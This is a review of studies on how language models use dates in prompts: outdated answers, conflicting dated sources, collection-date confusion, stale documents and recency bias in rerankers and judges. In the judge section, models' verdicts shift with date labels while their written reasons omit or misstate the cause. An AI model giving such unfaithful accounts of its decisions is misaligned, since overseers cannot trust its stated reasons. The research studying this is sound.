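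Adding a date to the question worked much better with reasoning on. When the question included an "as of" date, seven of eight reasoning models never gave only the old province, and the eighth, Meta's Muse-Glimmer, did so in 31% of answers. With today's date in the system prompt instead, GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 still gave only the old province in 70% to 78% of answers. Reasoning alone was not enough. Without any cue about the date, turning reasoning on reduced the share of Sonnet 5.5's answers that gave only the new province from 51% to 9%, mostly because the model began to name both provinces, with the old one first.

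Giving models a tool that returns the current date didn't help much. When reasoning was off and they weren't told to call the tool, five of six models never did. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of the questions but still gave the old province in each of those answers. It applied the date in most answers only when reasoning was on and it was told to call the tool. Even then, 29% of its answers gave only the old province.

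A date in the system prompt can help, as it did for Muse-Glimmer. The model's standard prompt format includes a block stating its knowledge cutoff and today's date. With no other cue, it gave only the new province for 55% of absorbed wards when the block was included and 9% when it wasn't. Perhaps the model learned to use the date there because Meta trained it with that block, but the experiment can't confirm this.

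The researchers also tried a date before the reform. With "today is January 1, 2025" in the system prompt, every model gave 80% to 100% old-only answers, which is correct for that date. Most models already did so without a date, so the clearest evidence comes from Opus 5.5, whose old-only rate had been 6% on the same wards. With "as of January 2025" in the question, nine of 11 models gave 88% to 100% old-only answers, but GPT-6-Luna and HY4 gave only 45% or 46%.

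The researchers designed these position comparisons after seeing their main results, and ran most of them only once. In the few tests they repeated, rates varied by up to 10 points, so small differences between models mean little.

### Facts that could have changed but didn't

On the kept units, where the old answer is still right, most of the models that knew about the reform didn't over-update. When the question included an "as of" date, the larger Claude models (Sonnet, Opus and Fable), GPT-5.5, GPT-6 and DeepSeek all stayed within 3 points of their accuracy without a date. Adding the date corrected outdated answers from Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, but it also lowered their accuracy by 18 to 21 points on kept wards, and by 22 to 28 points when the question didn't name the province. They placed these wards in a neighbouring province, although the prompt gave no new information except a date.

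Models over-updated more on harder questions. When the researchers asked which ward an old ward now belongs to, adding the date lowered Sonnet 5.5's accuracy by 22 points and Muse-Glimmer's by 20 on wards that had kept their names. Haiku 5.5's accuracy on these wards fell by 21 points with reasoning on and 2 with it off. Models have learned much less about individual wards than about provinces. Sonnet 5.5 may have learned that most wards changed but not which ones didn't. Guessing that a ward changed would then be reasonable, but it would be wrong for the wards that kept their names.

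Naming the reorganization in the question was riskier than giving a date. It lowered Haiku 5.5's accuracy on this ward question by 61 points with reasoning on, and Sonnet 5.5's by 33. It also led some models that hadn't passed the knowledge test to guess. MiniMax-M3 went from 0% to 43% correct on absorbed wards, probably by picking a plausible neighbouring ward. With only a date, MiniMax-M3 and two similar models stayed between 1% and 8%.

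Giving the date in an earlier message or a tool result corrected few outdated answers, but it didn't change any answers on kept wards. Telling DeepSeek the date and having it rewrite each question lowered the old-only rate for all six models that answered the rewritten questions, but they lost 8 to 12 points on kept units.

### Facts that have nothing to do with the date

Changing the date in a prompt can change some answers even when the date is irrelevant to the question, as in algebra or anatomy. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) tested six open models on exam questions, mathematics, coding and following instructions, changing only the date in the system prompt. When one ordinary date from 2024 to 2026 was replaced with another, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. The overall score changed by only about 2 points, because most of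 the losses and gains cancelled out.

The effect of the date on accuracy looks like noise. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with every date in 2024 and found no tendency for later dates to raise or lower accuracy; the median correlation was 0.02. A date that helped a model on one test was no more likely than chance to help it on another. Moving the date by one day flipped 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing how many questions the computer processes at once. Rewording the system prompt in six ways caused about as much variation as changing the date.

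Their headline figures are larger, with gaps of up to 6 points on multiple-choice questions, but these compare the best and worst dates of a whole year. With that many dates, some will score unusually high or low by luck. The average gap on multiple-choice questions was 2.5 points. Asking a model to reason step by step increased the variation, at least for the one model tested this way, probably because an early difference in wording can change the rest of the reasoning.

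Strange dates can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Zahran and colleagues searched for the dates that would most change a model's output, and found one in the year 3846 that cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on exam questions by 36.5 points. They traced the large drops in the two Llama models mostly to refusals to answer. The other four models had no statistically significant losses, and no real date between 2024 and 2026 caused a significant loss in any model.

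This noise also affects experiments on other recency cues. Some models and services insert today's date automatically, so a neutral prompt may already contain a date cue. If researchers run the neutral prompt on Monday and the cued prompt on Tuesday, a few percent of the answers may change just because the inserted date changed.

### Telling a model to answer from the past

Researchers sometimes want a model to ignore recent information. To test whether it can forecast, for example, they may tell it to act as if its knowledge ended in 2018. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that this worked about 82.5% of the time for direct questions about facts and 70.0% for the meanings of words, but only 19.2% when a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model given a 2018 cutoff should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, because the pandemic that delayed them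 came after the cutoff. Two reasoning models did better on these indirect questions, with DeepSeek-R1 at 70% to 72% and OpenAI's o3 at 48% to 53%.

A past date in the prompt can't guarantee that a model ignores what happened afterwards. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) got better results by having the model first restate its cutoff and then recall a relevant fact from before it. This raised GPT-4o's success rate on indirect questions, by a stricter measure, from 50.5% to 66.4%, while adding "Let's think step by step" lowered it to 25.1%. They also gave Llama 3.3 a cutoff and asked whether each of 900 historical events had ever happened. The basic instruction succeeded 67.3% of the time when the cutoff was the year of the event and 74.9% when it was nine years earlier. *ExAnte* (2025) likewise found that GPT, Gemini and Claude models used more later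 knowledge when the gap between the cutoff and the event was short.

### When a date is worth adding

Adding a date helps most when a fact has changed and the model has learned the new answer but still gives the old one. The date should go in the question, preferably with reasoning turned on. Putting today's date only in the system prompt doesn't reliably correct outdated answers, although a few models do use it well. If the model never learned the new answer, a date can't supply it, so the user needs a source that contains it.

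Adding a date mainly hurts accuracy on facts that could have changed but didn't, especially when the model has learned that a change took place but not exactly what it affected. Most models did well on provinces that were kept, but Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 lost enough accuracy that anyone adding dates to questions should check unchanged facts too. For stable facts, an ordinary date in the system prompt doesn't consistently help or hurt accuracy, though it can still change individual answers.

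The evidence for these differences comes mainly from questions about one reform in one country. Those questions use names the reform abolished, which hint at an older period. A question about the current head of a company contains no such hint, so adding a date may help less.

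## Which answer do models give when differently dated passages disagree?

The passages in a prompt can have different dates, and the facts they describe may have changed between those dates. With the NATO passages from June 2020 and April 2024 described earlier, the later figure is correct for a question about today, and the earlier one for a question about 2021. A model has to compare each passage's date with the date the question is about. In experiments, models respond to dates, some very strongly, but many also respond to dates that are irrelevant to the answer. When the prompt contains only an old passage, they often follow it even if they give the current answer without it.

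### Event time and text order

*What Counts as Evidence?* tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In one of them, the question is whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet at 14:00. A trusted record gives its location at 10:00, and two sources give conflicting reports. Call the two possible answers A and B. The researchers varied whether the report supporting B described 08:00 or 12:00 and, independently, whether it came first or second in the prompt. This gives two measures:

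- Event-time effect: the share of answers choosing B when its report describes 12:00, minus the share when it describes 08:00, averaged over both orders.
- Text-order effect: the share choosing B when its report comes first, minus the share when it comes second, averaged over both times.

Each time appears equally often in each position, so a preference for the last report can't produce an event-time effect. A negative text-order effect means the model favors the last report.

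A third measure concerns reliability. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight, and the researchers swapped these track records while keeping everything else the same. The table gives results for eight of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

| Change in choices (percentage points) | Event time | Text order | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|
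| GPT-6 Sol | 99.8 | −0.2 | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 87.0 | 1.0 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69.5 | −28.1 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | −13.8 | 6.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52.3 | −43.7 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3 | −2.3 | 33.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 17.0 | 39.4 | 0.4 |

All 12 models that gave enough usable answers chose B more often when its report described the later time, by 17.0 to 99.8 points. A report's position mattered almost as much as its time for Qwen3.5-27B, and more for InternVL3.5-14B, which leaned towards whichever report was placed first.

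The scenario doesn't establish a correct answer, because nobody checked where the binder was at 14:00, someone could have moved it after 12:00, and either source could be mistaken. The percentages therefore measure how much a cue changes a model's choices, and a higher percentage isn't a better score. Giving event time some weight is clearly reasonable, because a report about 08:00 describes an earlier time than the trusted record from 10:00 and adds little about 14:00. But the scenario doesn't determine how much weight is right, so it can't show whether GPT-6 Sol relies on time too much or Claude Opus 4.7 too little. When the researchers added a trusted record of the location at 14:00, 11 of the 13 models answered correctly at least 96% of the time.

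Eight of the 12 models responded more to event time than to the sources' track records. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, identified the more reliable source in 99.5% of cases when asked directly, but swapping the track records never changed its choices, while changing the event time moved them by 44.2 points. The two cues may not be equally strong, since a four-hour difference in event time and a difference between seven and four correct reports can't be measured on a common scale.

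### Restating the evidence

The researchers then tried to change how three of the Qwen models used the evidence. Just before the question, they inserted one of four additions, none of which contained new evidence. The last was a weighting principle, which told the model to consider each source's reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events, and not to let the order of the text alone decide. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B on all 500 scenarios:

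| Added before the question (effects in points) | Event time | Text order | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.0 | −41.8 | 1.0 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 59.2 | −16.0 | 0.2 |
| The relevant facts again, in prose | 82.8 | −6.6 | 25.6 |
| The same facts, organized as a ledger | 82.3 | −2.1 | 25.2 |
| The ledger and the weighting principle | 70.5 | −1.7 | 64.4 |

Repeating the facts made the model respond much more to event time. Although the weighting principle mentions time, it raised the effect of the track record by 39.2 points and lowered the effect of event time by 11.8, perhaps because the model gave other evidence more weight. In Qwen3.6-27B, the principle raised the track-record effect by 47.2 points and left the event-time effect at about 90. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the track record had almost no effect under any condition, and the principle lowered the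 event-time effect from 44.7 points to 35.5.

Irrelevant text alone cut position effects by more than half in the two larger models but raised them from 16.7 to 34.9 points in Qwen3.5-9B. As in Fitch's experiment, a position effect measured with one prompt format is a poor predictor of the effect with another.

### When the newer source is always right

*When Text and Numbers Disagree* used conflicts that have a correct answer. It tested seven open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on an invented risk score that rises or falls over time. Each prompt contained a list of readings and a verbal summary, and the model had to predict whether the next value would be high or low. The two sources always pointed to opposite answers.

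In the recency test, the two sources covered different periods, both had timestamps, and the more recent one was always right. In the reliability test, both sources covered the same period, but the researchers damaged one by either removing half of its readings or adding a note that the observations behind the summary were incomplete or corrupted. The undamaged source was always right. Models picked the correct source more consistently in the recency test.

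Without either cue, the Qwen models tended to rely on the numbers, while the Llama and Mistral models relied more on text. Adding dates made the models behave more alike. Gemma 2 stayed accurate whichever source came first, but performance was generally better when the newer source came last in the prompt.

The newer source was always right, so a model could have scored perfectly by always choosing the latest timestamp. The results therefore don't show that the models handle dates well. The two tests are also hard to compare, because a list missing half its readings can still show a clear trend, so a model might have good reason to keep using it.

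Models made the largest errors in a third test, which included an incorrect forecast that an outside tool had supposedly made from the same observations. When the observations came before the forecast, some Qwen and Gemma models were almost never right. The forecast may have influenced the answers because it came from a tool, but it was also the only source about the exact minute in question. The next experiment suggests that this kind of match with the question can strongly influence answers even when it is irrelevant.

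### A page's contents and the date of its copy

A web page can have several dates, and only some of them indicate how current its contents are. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, tested whether models confuse them. They gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page and asked about a fact that differed between them. In one example, the question is which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris plays for. Three kinds of date are involved:

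- The question date is the date the question is about, here 16 July 2025.
- The revision date is when that version of the page was last edited. The older version, from 30 August 2024, lists the Columbus Blue Jackets. The newer one, from 8 July 2025, lists the Boston Bruins, with the Blue Jackets among his former teams.
- The collection date is when a program fetched a copy of that version. Fetching an old version today doesn't update its contents.

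The right answer is the Bruins, whatever the collection dates are. The prompt explained what both the revision date and the collection date meant. The researchers then swapped the two collection dates and left everything else unchanged:

| Arrangement | Older version (Blue Jackets) collected | Newer version (Bruins) collected |
|---|---|---|
| First | 17 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| Second | 16 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

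Across 595 pages, five open models were 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points less accurate in the second arrangement. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%, and Microsoft's Phi-4 from 51.0% to 3.7%. The models mostly gave the outdated answer instead, and the share of such answers rose by 37.6 to 49.8 points. The researchers ran every arrangement once with the older version first and once with the newer version first, so position can't explain the difference.

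A follow-up on 128 other pages included prompts without collection dates and prompts in which neither date matched the question date:

| Collection dates (% correct) | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-4 | Mistral-24B | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None shown | 61.3 | 46.9 | 60.9 | 68.4 | 71.5 |
| Newer version on the question date, older one day after | 64.5 | 50.0 | 64.1 | 67.6 | 73.4 |
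| Older version on the question date, newer one day after | 26.2 | 7.0 | 16.4 | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| Newer version one day after, older seven days after | 46.1 | 41.4 | 43.8 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| Older version one day after, newer seven days after | 45.7 | 12.9 | 11.7 | 27.3 | 20.7 |

Showing collection dates improved these models' accuracy slightly at best and sometimes reduced it sharply. Compared with showing no collection dates, accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +3.2 points when the date of the newer, correct version matched the question date. Accuracy was 5.5 to 17.1 points lower when that date was closer to the question date than the older version's but didn't match it, and 35 to 51 points lower when the older version's date matched.

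### Closeness to the question date

The models weren't choosing the version with the newest collection date. In the hockey example, the misleading arrangement gives the Blue Jackets version a collection date of 16 July and the Bruins version a later one, so choosing the later version would have produced the right answer.

A second test, on 497 pages, showed that the models weren't simply choosing the earliest version either. The researchers used the question date and the day before it as the two collection dates. When the outdated version had the question date, which was the later of the two, accuracy was still 29.0 to 39.6 points lower than in the reverse arrangement. In both tests, the models favored the version whose collection date matched the date in the question.

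Swapping the dates on the 595 pages lowered most models' scores even when neither collection date matched the question date exactly. With one version collected a day after the question date and the other a week after, four of the models lost 28.2 to 38.9 points, while Qwen2.5-7B showed no clear effect. The swap also lowered scores when the date formats differed. When the question gave its date as "January 16, 2025" and the collection dates stayed in numerical form, all five models lost 31.6 to 53.1 points.

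These results don't show that models generally pick the passage with the date nearest the question. When both collection dates were months after the question date, swapping them changed accuracy by at most 6.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Even when the dates were near the question date, giving the correct version the closer one didn't always help. On the 595 pages, Qwen2.5-72B scored 61.1% in that arrangement and 68.9% when both versions had the same collection date.

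Clearer instructions about the collection date hardly reduced the loss in accuracy. When Oh and colleagues told the models not to use that date to choose between versions, the swap still lowered accuracy by 37.9 to 50.8 points, compared with 37.9 to 52.7 under the original prompt. When they told the models that both texts were archived copies and that fetching an old copy doesn't update it, the drop was 42.2 to 57.8 points. In a related test, the researchers labelled the dates as administrative and unrelated to how current the text was. On questions about the later date, accuracy was still 7.6 to 25.4 points lower when both versions carried the question date than when the dates pointed to the right version. The drop with collection dates was about the same.

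The effect occurs even when models have no stored knowledge of the facts. On 128 invented records, such as a fictional company that moves its headquarters, the swap lowered accuracy by 92.2 to 95.7 percentage points. Without collection dates, the same models were right at least 96.9% of the time. The losses were even larger than on Wikipedia pages, possibly because the invented records lacked other clues, such as a list of former teams.

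### Reasoning and newer models

Letting Qwen3.5-35B reason before answering reduced its loss on the 128 pages from 30.1 points to 11.1. This is the cleanest test of reasoning in the study because the model and all other settings stayed the same. Reasoning doesn't protect every model, though. Ministral-3-14B and Nemotron-3-Nano also reasoned before answering, and they lost 13.1 and 51.8 points.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were much less affected. Swapping the collection dates lowered their accuracy on the Wikipedia pages by 0.4 to 2.3 points, depending on the model and its reasoning effort, and all of these differences could be due to chance. The models didn't get the answers from memory, since without the passages and with high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra answered only 21.9% of the questions correctly and Fable 5.1 7.8%.

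On the invented records, both models were always right at high effort. At low effort, Fable 5.1's score dropped by 14.1 points, mostly because the test counted only exact answers and the model often added explanation or mentioned both the old and the new answer. It gave only the old answer in one of 256 replies. The study can't show whether reasoning is why these two models do better, since users can't switch it off in either one.

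The effect could matter in practice if a search tool fetched an old mirror of a page today and took a newer copy from yesterday's cache, because the older text would then have the later collection date. Web-scraping services such as Firecrawl and Diffbot provide collection dates. But nobody has measured how often models' prompts include dates that mislead in this way, so the losses in the experiment aren't error rates for real search tools.

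### One outdated document and a correct answer

A model can also give an outdated answer because the prompt contains no newer text. Benchmarks such as HoH (2025) measure how outdated information affects answers based on retrieved documents. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) studies a simple case in which the prompt contains one outdated document and the model can give the current answer without that document.

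The researchers collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. One was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which had required judges to defer to federal agencies for four decades. For each reversal, they wrote a short document, based on an official source, that gave the old position and its year. They then counted how many of a model's initially correct answers became wrong or unclear after it read the document.

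On the medical questions, they also varied the heading. One version read "Retrieved documentation from" followed by the year, while the other called the same old advice "Most current". Some prompts added an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with what the model already knew:

| Right answers lost (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral heading | 37.3 | 30.2 |
| "Most current" heading | 60.8 | 34.0 |
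| Neutral heading, told to follow the document | 74.5 | 66.0 |
| "Most current" heading, told to follow the document | 76.5 | 66.0 |

Even with the neutral heading and a visible date, both models lost about a third of their correct answers. The "most current" heading comes close to a direct test of a recency label, which the experiments on wrong claims described earlier did not include. With this heading, the number of lost answers rose from 19 to 31 of 51 for Qwen and from 16 to 18 of 53 for Llama, though the increase for Llama could be chance. The label may not account for the whole increase, because the "most current" version also introduced the advice with the words "Recommended approach". When the models were told to follow the document, the label made no detectable difference.

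With that instruction, four open models lost 66% to 91% of their correct answers in medicine and 17% to 35% in software. Some of this loss occurred because the models followed the prompt. When the document was current, the same instruction led models to give the right answer to at least 97% of the medical questions they hadn't answered correctly without it. Outdated documents also affected a more capable model, GPT-5.5, which lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers in a separate stress test.

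When instructed to follow the document, the two smaller models often made errors even on advice they labelled as superseded or uncertain. Ahmed and colleagues collected these labels in separate prompts, asking the models whether each medical recommendation was current, superseded or uncertain. Llama labelled all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded, but still failed to keep its correct answer in 35 of 53 cases. It also labelled 39 of the 87 current recommendations as superseded, so the label didn't identify outdated advice very precisely. Qwen labelled most of the outdated advice as uncertain and gave up its correct answer in 36 of the 49 cases with that label.

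### Knowing when a text stopped applying

A guideline from 2010 may still apply, while one from last year may already have been withdrawn. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models distinguish a document's age from whether it still applies. They used 50 reversals for which official sources showed when the old position had ended. They kept the document the same and set the evaluation date in the prompt either before or after the change. A model that took account of the change would give the old answer for the earlier date and the new answer for the later one.

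They subtracted the share of old answers at the later date from the share at the earlier date, so 100 points would be a perfect switch:

| Drop in old answers after the change (points) | Document and evaluation dates only | End of validity stated in prose | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
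| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Even the larger models rarely switched answers when the prompt gave only dates, but they switched almost every time once it stated when the old position had stopped applying.

Dates alone have a small effect partly because the evaluation date shows how much time has passed, but not whether the rule has changed. A model that never learned about the reversal can't infer it from two dates, so relying on the only document it has may be its best option. The result is more troubling when the model has learned the new answer, as in the tests of lost answers. *ViAdminShift* similarly found that most models that had learned about Vietnam's reform failed to apply today's date when it was in the system prompt.

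The explicit end date makes the task much easier because the model only has to check whether one date comes before another, which the larger models can clearly do. But most web pages don't state when they will stop being correct, and their authors usually can't know. Someone has to add the end date later, for instance by marking a guideline as withdrawn when a new one replaces it.

### What a preference for newer text explains

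Models would behave as they did in the cabinet and risk-score experiments if they preferred either newer text or text about a time close to the one in the question. In both experiments, every observation comes from before the time the question asks about, so the latest observation is also the closest. For a question about 14:00, a report about 12:00 is both newer and closer than one about 08:00. Both preferences also lead to the same passage for most questions about the present.

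A question about the past may call for an older passage rather than the newest one. Asked which team Jordan Harris played for on 1 September 2024, a model should answer from the older version of his page. Oh and colleagues tested such questions on the 595 pages, with revision dates shown but no collection dates. Accuracy was 15.0 to 30.9 points lower when the prompt contained both versions than when it contained only the one that existed at the time. The models were evidently not very good at choosing the version closest to the question date. Some may have favored the newer text, but a second, conflicting text could also have lowered accuracy whatever its date.

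The collection-date results are harder to explain by a preference for newer text. The newer version had the later revision date in every arrangement, yet the models still switched to the older one when its collection date matched the question date. But the researchers never ran the swap without the revision dates, so the study doesn't show how much those dates limited the switch. The study also tested the date a copy was collected, not the date of publication, and a newer publication date might influence models more strongly. Testing that requires putting different dates on the same text, because two versions of a page differ in content as well as age.

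A preference for newer text also doesn't help when the prompt contains a single outdated document, because the model has no second passage to prefer and its own knowledge has no date to compare with the document's. If the model treats whatever is in the prompt as newer than its training, it may trust an old document for that reason. This could explain the losses that Ahmed and colleagues found, but so could a general tendency to follow documents, and their experiments don't separate the two.

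## Do models rate the same text higher when it carries a newer date?

Models generally favored text with a newer date when researchers put different dates on the same text and had the models sort search results or choose the better of two answers. Because the text was the same, only the date can explain a consistent change in how a model rated it. The effect on search results is less certain than it appears from the published figures. The researchers did not test whether users would have received more wrong answers.

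The date can change how good a text is, even when the wording stays the same. For example, "The city now has two million residents" may be true in an article from 2025 but false in one from 1950. A preference for the newer label is clearly a bias only when the date doesn't affect how good the text is.

### Dates on search results

In many search systems, a fast keyword method finds perhaps 100 candidate passages, and a language model then sorts them by relevance, a step called reranking. Fang and colleagues tested seven models as rerankers on 129 queries from two collections built in 2021 and 2022 for TREC, a program for evaluating search technology.

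Each model first ranked 100 undated passages per query. The researchers then put "Published on" and an invented date in front of every passage and had the model rerank its list. The passage in last place got 1 January 2025, and each place above it got a date one year earlier, so the top passage was dated 1926. If the model ranked only by date, newest first, it would reverse the list.

| Model | Top ten newer by (years), 2021 / 2022 collection | Average places moved per passage, 2021 / 2022 collection |
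|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.91 / 4.78 | 5.0 / 5.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.80 / 2.18 | 2.6 / 2.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.24 / 2.97 | 3.6 / 3.8 |
| GPT-4 | 1.32 / 1.86 | 2.1 / 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.30 / 1.40 | 1.8 / 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.05 / 2.79 | 3.5 / 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.82 / 1.46 | 1.9 / 2.3 |

The mean publication year of the top ten passages moved forward for every model, by up to 4.78 years. Single passages moved by as many as 95 places. Every model showed the effect, though larger models showed less of it than smaller ones from the same company.

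The size of the shifts in the table depends on the dates being spaced one year apart. Completely reversing the list would have made the top ten 90 years newer on average. Replacing just one of the ten with a passage from 48 places further down would produce a shift of about 4.78 years. The dates therefore changed some of the top results but were far from determining the ranking.

The model's response to dates may explain only part of the shift. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that entered from below made the group newer, even if the model ignored the dates. Some passages would probably have moved anyway, because the model ranks only ten at a time and the second ranking started from a different order than the first. Fang and colleagues don't report a second ranking without dates, or one with the dates reversed, so it is unclear how much of the shift the dates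 caused. Smaller models may also look more biased partly because their rankings are less stable.

The researchers also describe a seesaw, in which the top of the list gets newer and the bottom gets older. This adds little evidence, because the list contains the same 100 dates before and after, so if one part gets newer, the rest must get older. The paper doesn't report whether the dated rankings were less relevant to the queries.

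### Dates on pairs of passages

In a second experiment, the researchers gave four of the models pairs of passages that human assessors had graded equally relevant. After a model chose one passage from a pair, the researchers dated that passage 1980 and the other 2025, then asked again with the passages in the same order. On average, Llama-3-8B reversed its choice in 25.2% of pairs, Llama-3-70B in 21.0%, Qwen2.5-7B in 12.1% and Qwen2.5-72B in 8.9%.

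This is better evidence of a preference for newer dates, because it doesn't involve repeatedly sorting a long list. But the newer date always went to the passage the model had rejected, so every reversal counted as a move towards the newer text, whatever caused it. In the experiments on system prompts described earlier, changing an irrelevant date flipped roughly 4% to 7% of answers. The tasks were different, but this suggests that some of the reversals here could be noise, especially for Qwen2.5-72B. Giving both passages the same date would have shown how many reversals were noise.

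Using a larger model helped less consistently in this experiment. Llama-3-70B reversed fewer choices than the 8B model overall, but more when both passages were highly relevant (29.6% against 23.7%). Highly relevant passages are the most likely to reach the top of a real list.

Newer models have since replaced all seven, and the older results don't necessarily apply to them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that position bias, the best-known bias of models used as judges, had almost disappeared from the five 2026 language models it tested. All five still had a bias related to answer length, and labels suggesting authority still affected them. A preference for newer dates could have either disappeared or persisted in newer models.

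### Dates on answers

Developers often use a language model as a judge, which reads two answers and picks the better one. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. A line after each pair labelled one text as written "recently (in 2025)" and the other "a long time ago (in 1950)". The researchers then swapped the labels and left the texts in place.

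Their measure is the verdict shift rate:

verdict shift rate = share choosing text 1 when it is labelled 2025 − share choosing text 1 when it is labelled 1950

Text 2 always has the other label. A judge unaffected by the labels would score zero, and any preference for the first text cancels out.

| Judge and material | Chose text 1 labelled 2025 (%) | Chose text 1 labelled 1950 (%) | Verdict shift rate (points) |
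|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, factual answers | 72 | 42 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, factual answers | 58 | 42 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, stories | 77 | 61 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 77 | 73 | 4 |

The paper describes the rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but it calculates a net figure, in which flips in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-4o's rate of 30 points therefore means that at least 30 of its 100 verdicts changed. Gemini's 4 points on stories could easily be due to chance. The paper gives no results for unlabelled texts, so the models could be rating texts higher when they are dated 2025, lower when they are dated 1950, or both.

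The year affected GPT-4o more than a claim of expertise did. Changing the stated source of the factual answers between "human expert in the field" and "unknown source" shifted its verdicts by 18 points. This is one of the few comparisons of newness and authority on identical text, though a 75-year gap is an unusually strong cue, since search results more often differ by months or a few years.

The follow-up paper, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), is an extended version of the same study rather than a replication. It uses the same label wording and the same number of pairs from the same two sources, and it reports identical date effects for GPT-4o, so those results count only once. It replaces Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 2.0 Flash and adds four other models. On factual answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash shifted by 13 points, Qwen3-235B by 32, and Gemma 3 and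 Llama 3 70B by 37 each.

### What the judges gave as their reasons

The judges also had to write a brief reason for each choice. In the 2025 version, neither model ever mentioned the date label. GPT-4o's verdicts changed with the year, but it cited qualities such as clarity and completeness as its reasons.

On factual answers, Gemma 3 mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 in 57%, yet their verdicts shifted about as much as GPT-4o's. Mentioning the date evidently didn't stop it from affecting the choice. On stories, Gemma never mentioned the date and Qwen mentioned it in 5% of reasons, but both models' verdicts shifted by about 30 points. The models were told to give their choice before their reason, so they were explaining decisions they had already written down.

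### From a ranking to a user's answer

A search assistant usually passes only the top few passages to the model that writes the answer, so a newer date can change the answer only if it moves a passage into or out of that group. If the model receives ten passages, a move from 12th to 9th place can change the answer, but a move from 60th to 40th can't. Even then, the answer becomes wrong only if the added passage is wrong or the dropped one was needed, and the model relies on the passages it receives.

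Website owners could exploit a preference for newer dates. Fang and colleagues point out that most updates to web pages are minor, such as fixing a typo, but still reset the "last updated" date. If a system uses a judge model to choose between draft answers and shows it the dates of their sources, the judge could also pass the bias on to the final answer.

No published study appears to have changed only a date label and measured the effect on both the text's ranking and the correctness of the final answer. The evidence is strongest for the last step, from search results to answer. In the deep-research experiment described earlier, a single false document among the search results led more than half of the reports to adopt its conclusion. It is not known how often a newer date causes such a document to reach the model.

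*From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (Zhong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on the whole process. It describes an AI search system, developed with the Chinese search company Baidu, that was changed to judge pages by the estimated time their content describes instead of their publication date. After the change, the share of answers that passed an automatic check rose by 4.1 points. Human raters who didn't know which system was which also preferred the new answers, by a net 3.5% of queries. Relying on publication dates had apparently made some answers worse. But the check also covered completeness and logic, and the change was to how the search system handled time, so the result doesn't isolate a language model's reaction to a date label.

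*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) also points to search as a source of recency effects. The paper tested models on statutes as they stood at different times. With web search, scores were about 0.20 to 0.24 points higher for dates after October 2014 than for earlier ones. The models showed no significant gap when they answered from memory or from a curated collection of laws. Either a ranking that favors new pages or a shortage of web pages about old law could explain the gap with web search.

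### Is newness a fair tie-breaker?

Choosing the newer of two equally good passages is sensible when the facts may have changed. Ahmed and colleagues found that a reranker that combined relevance with recency and signs that a document had been replaced reduced the loss of correct answers to outdated documents by 4.6 to 10.0 points when the dates were accurate. However, their benchmark contains only changed facts, so it can't measure how much preferring newer text hurts accuracy on facts that haven't changed.

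A newer date is no reason to believe a text if the answer hasn't changed since the older text was written. For example, a search for when the Berlin Wall fell might return an encyclopedia entry from 1995 and a blog post from 2025. If both say 1989, choosing the newer one does no harm. If the blog post says 1990, its date doesn't make it more credible. Neither the reranking study nor the judge study separates questions with fixed answers from those whose answers change, and neither compares a correct text with an incorrect one and then swaps their dates.

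The pairs of equally relevant passages don't settle the question either, because a tie-breaker should apply to exactly such pairs. For the factual answers, a judge might reasonably suspect that an explanation from 1950 is out of date. The stories are more informative because a story doesn't become incorrect with age. GPT-4o's verdicts on them still shifted by 16 points, and Marioriyad and colleagues report a shift of 71 points for Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers chose pairs that differed in quality, so a date label that changed at least 71 of 100 verdicts did much more than break ties. But judging stories is a matter of taste, and the same models might treat settled facts differently.

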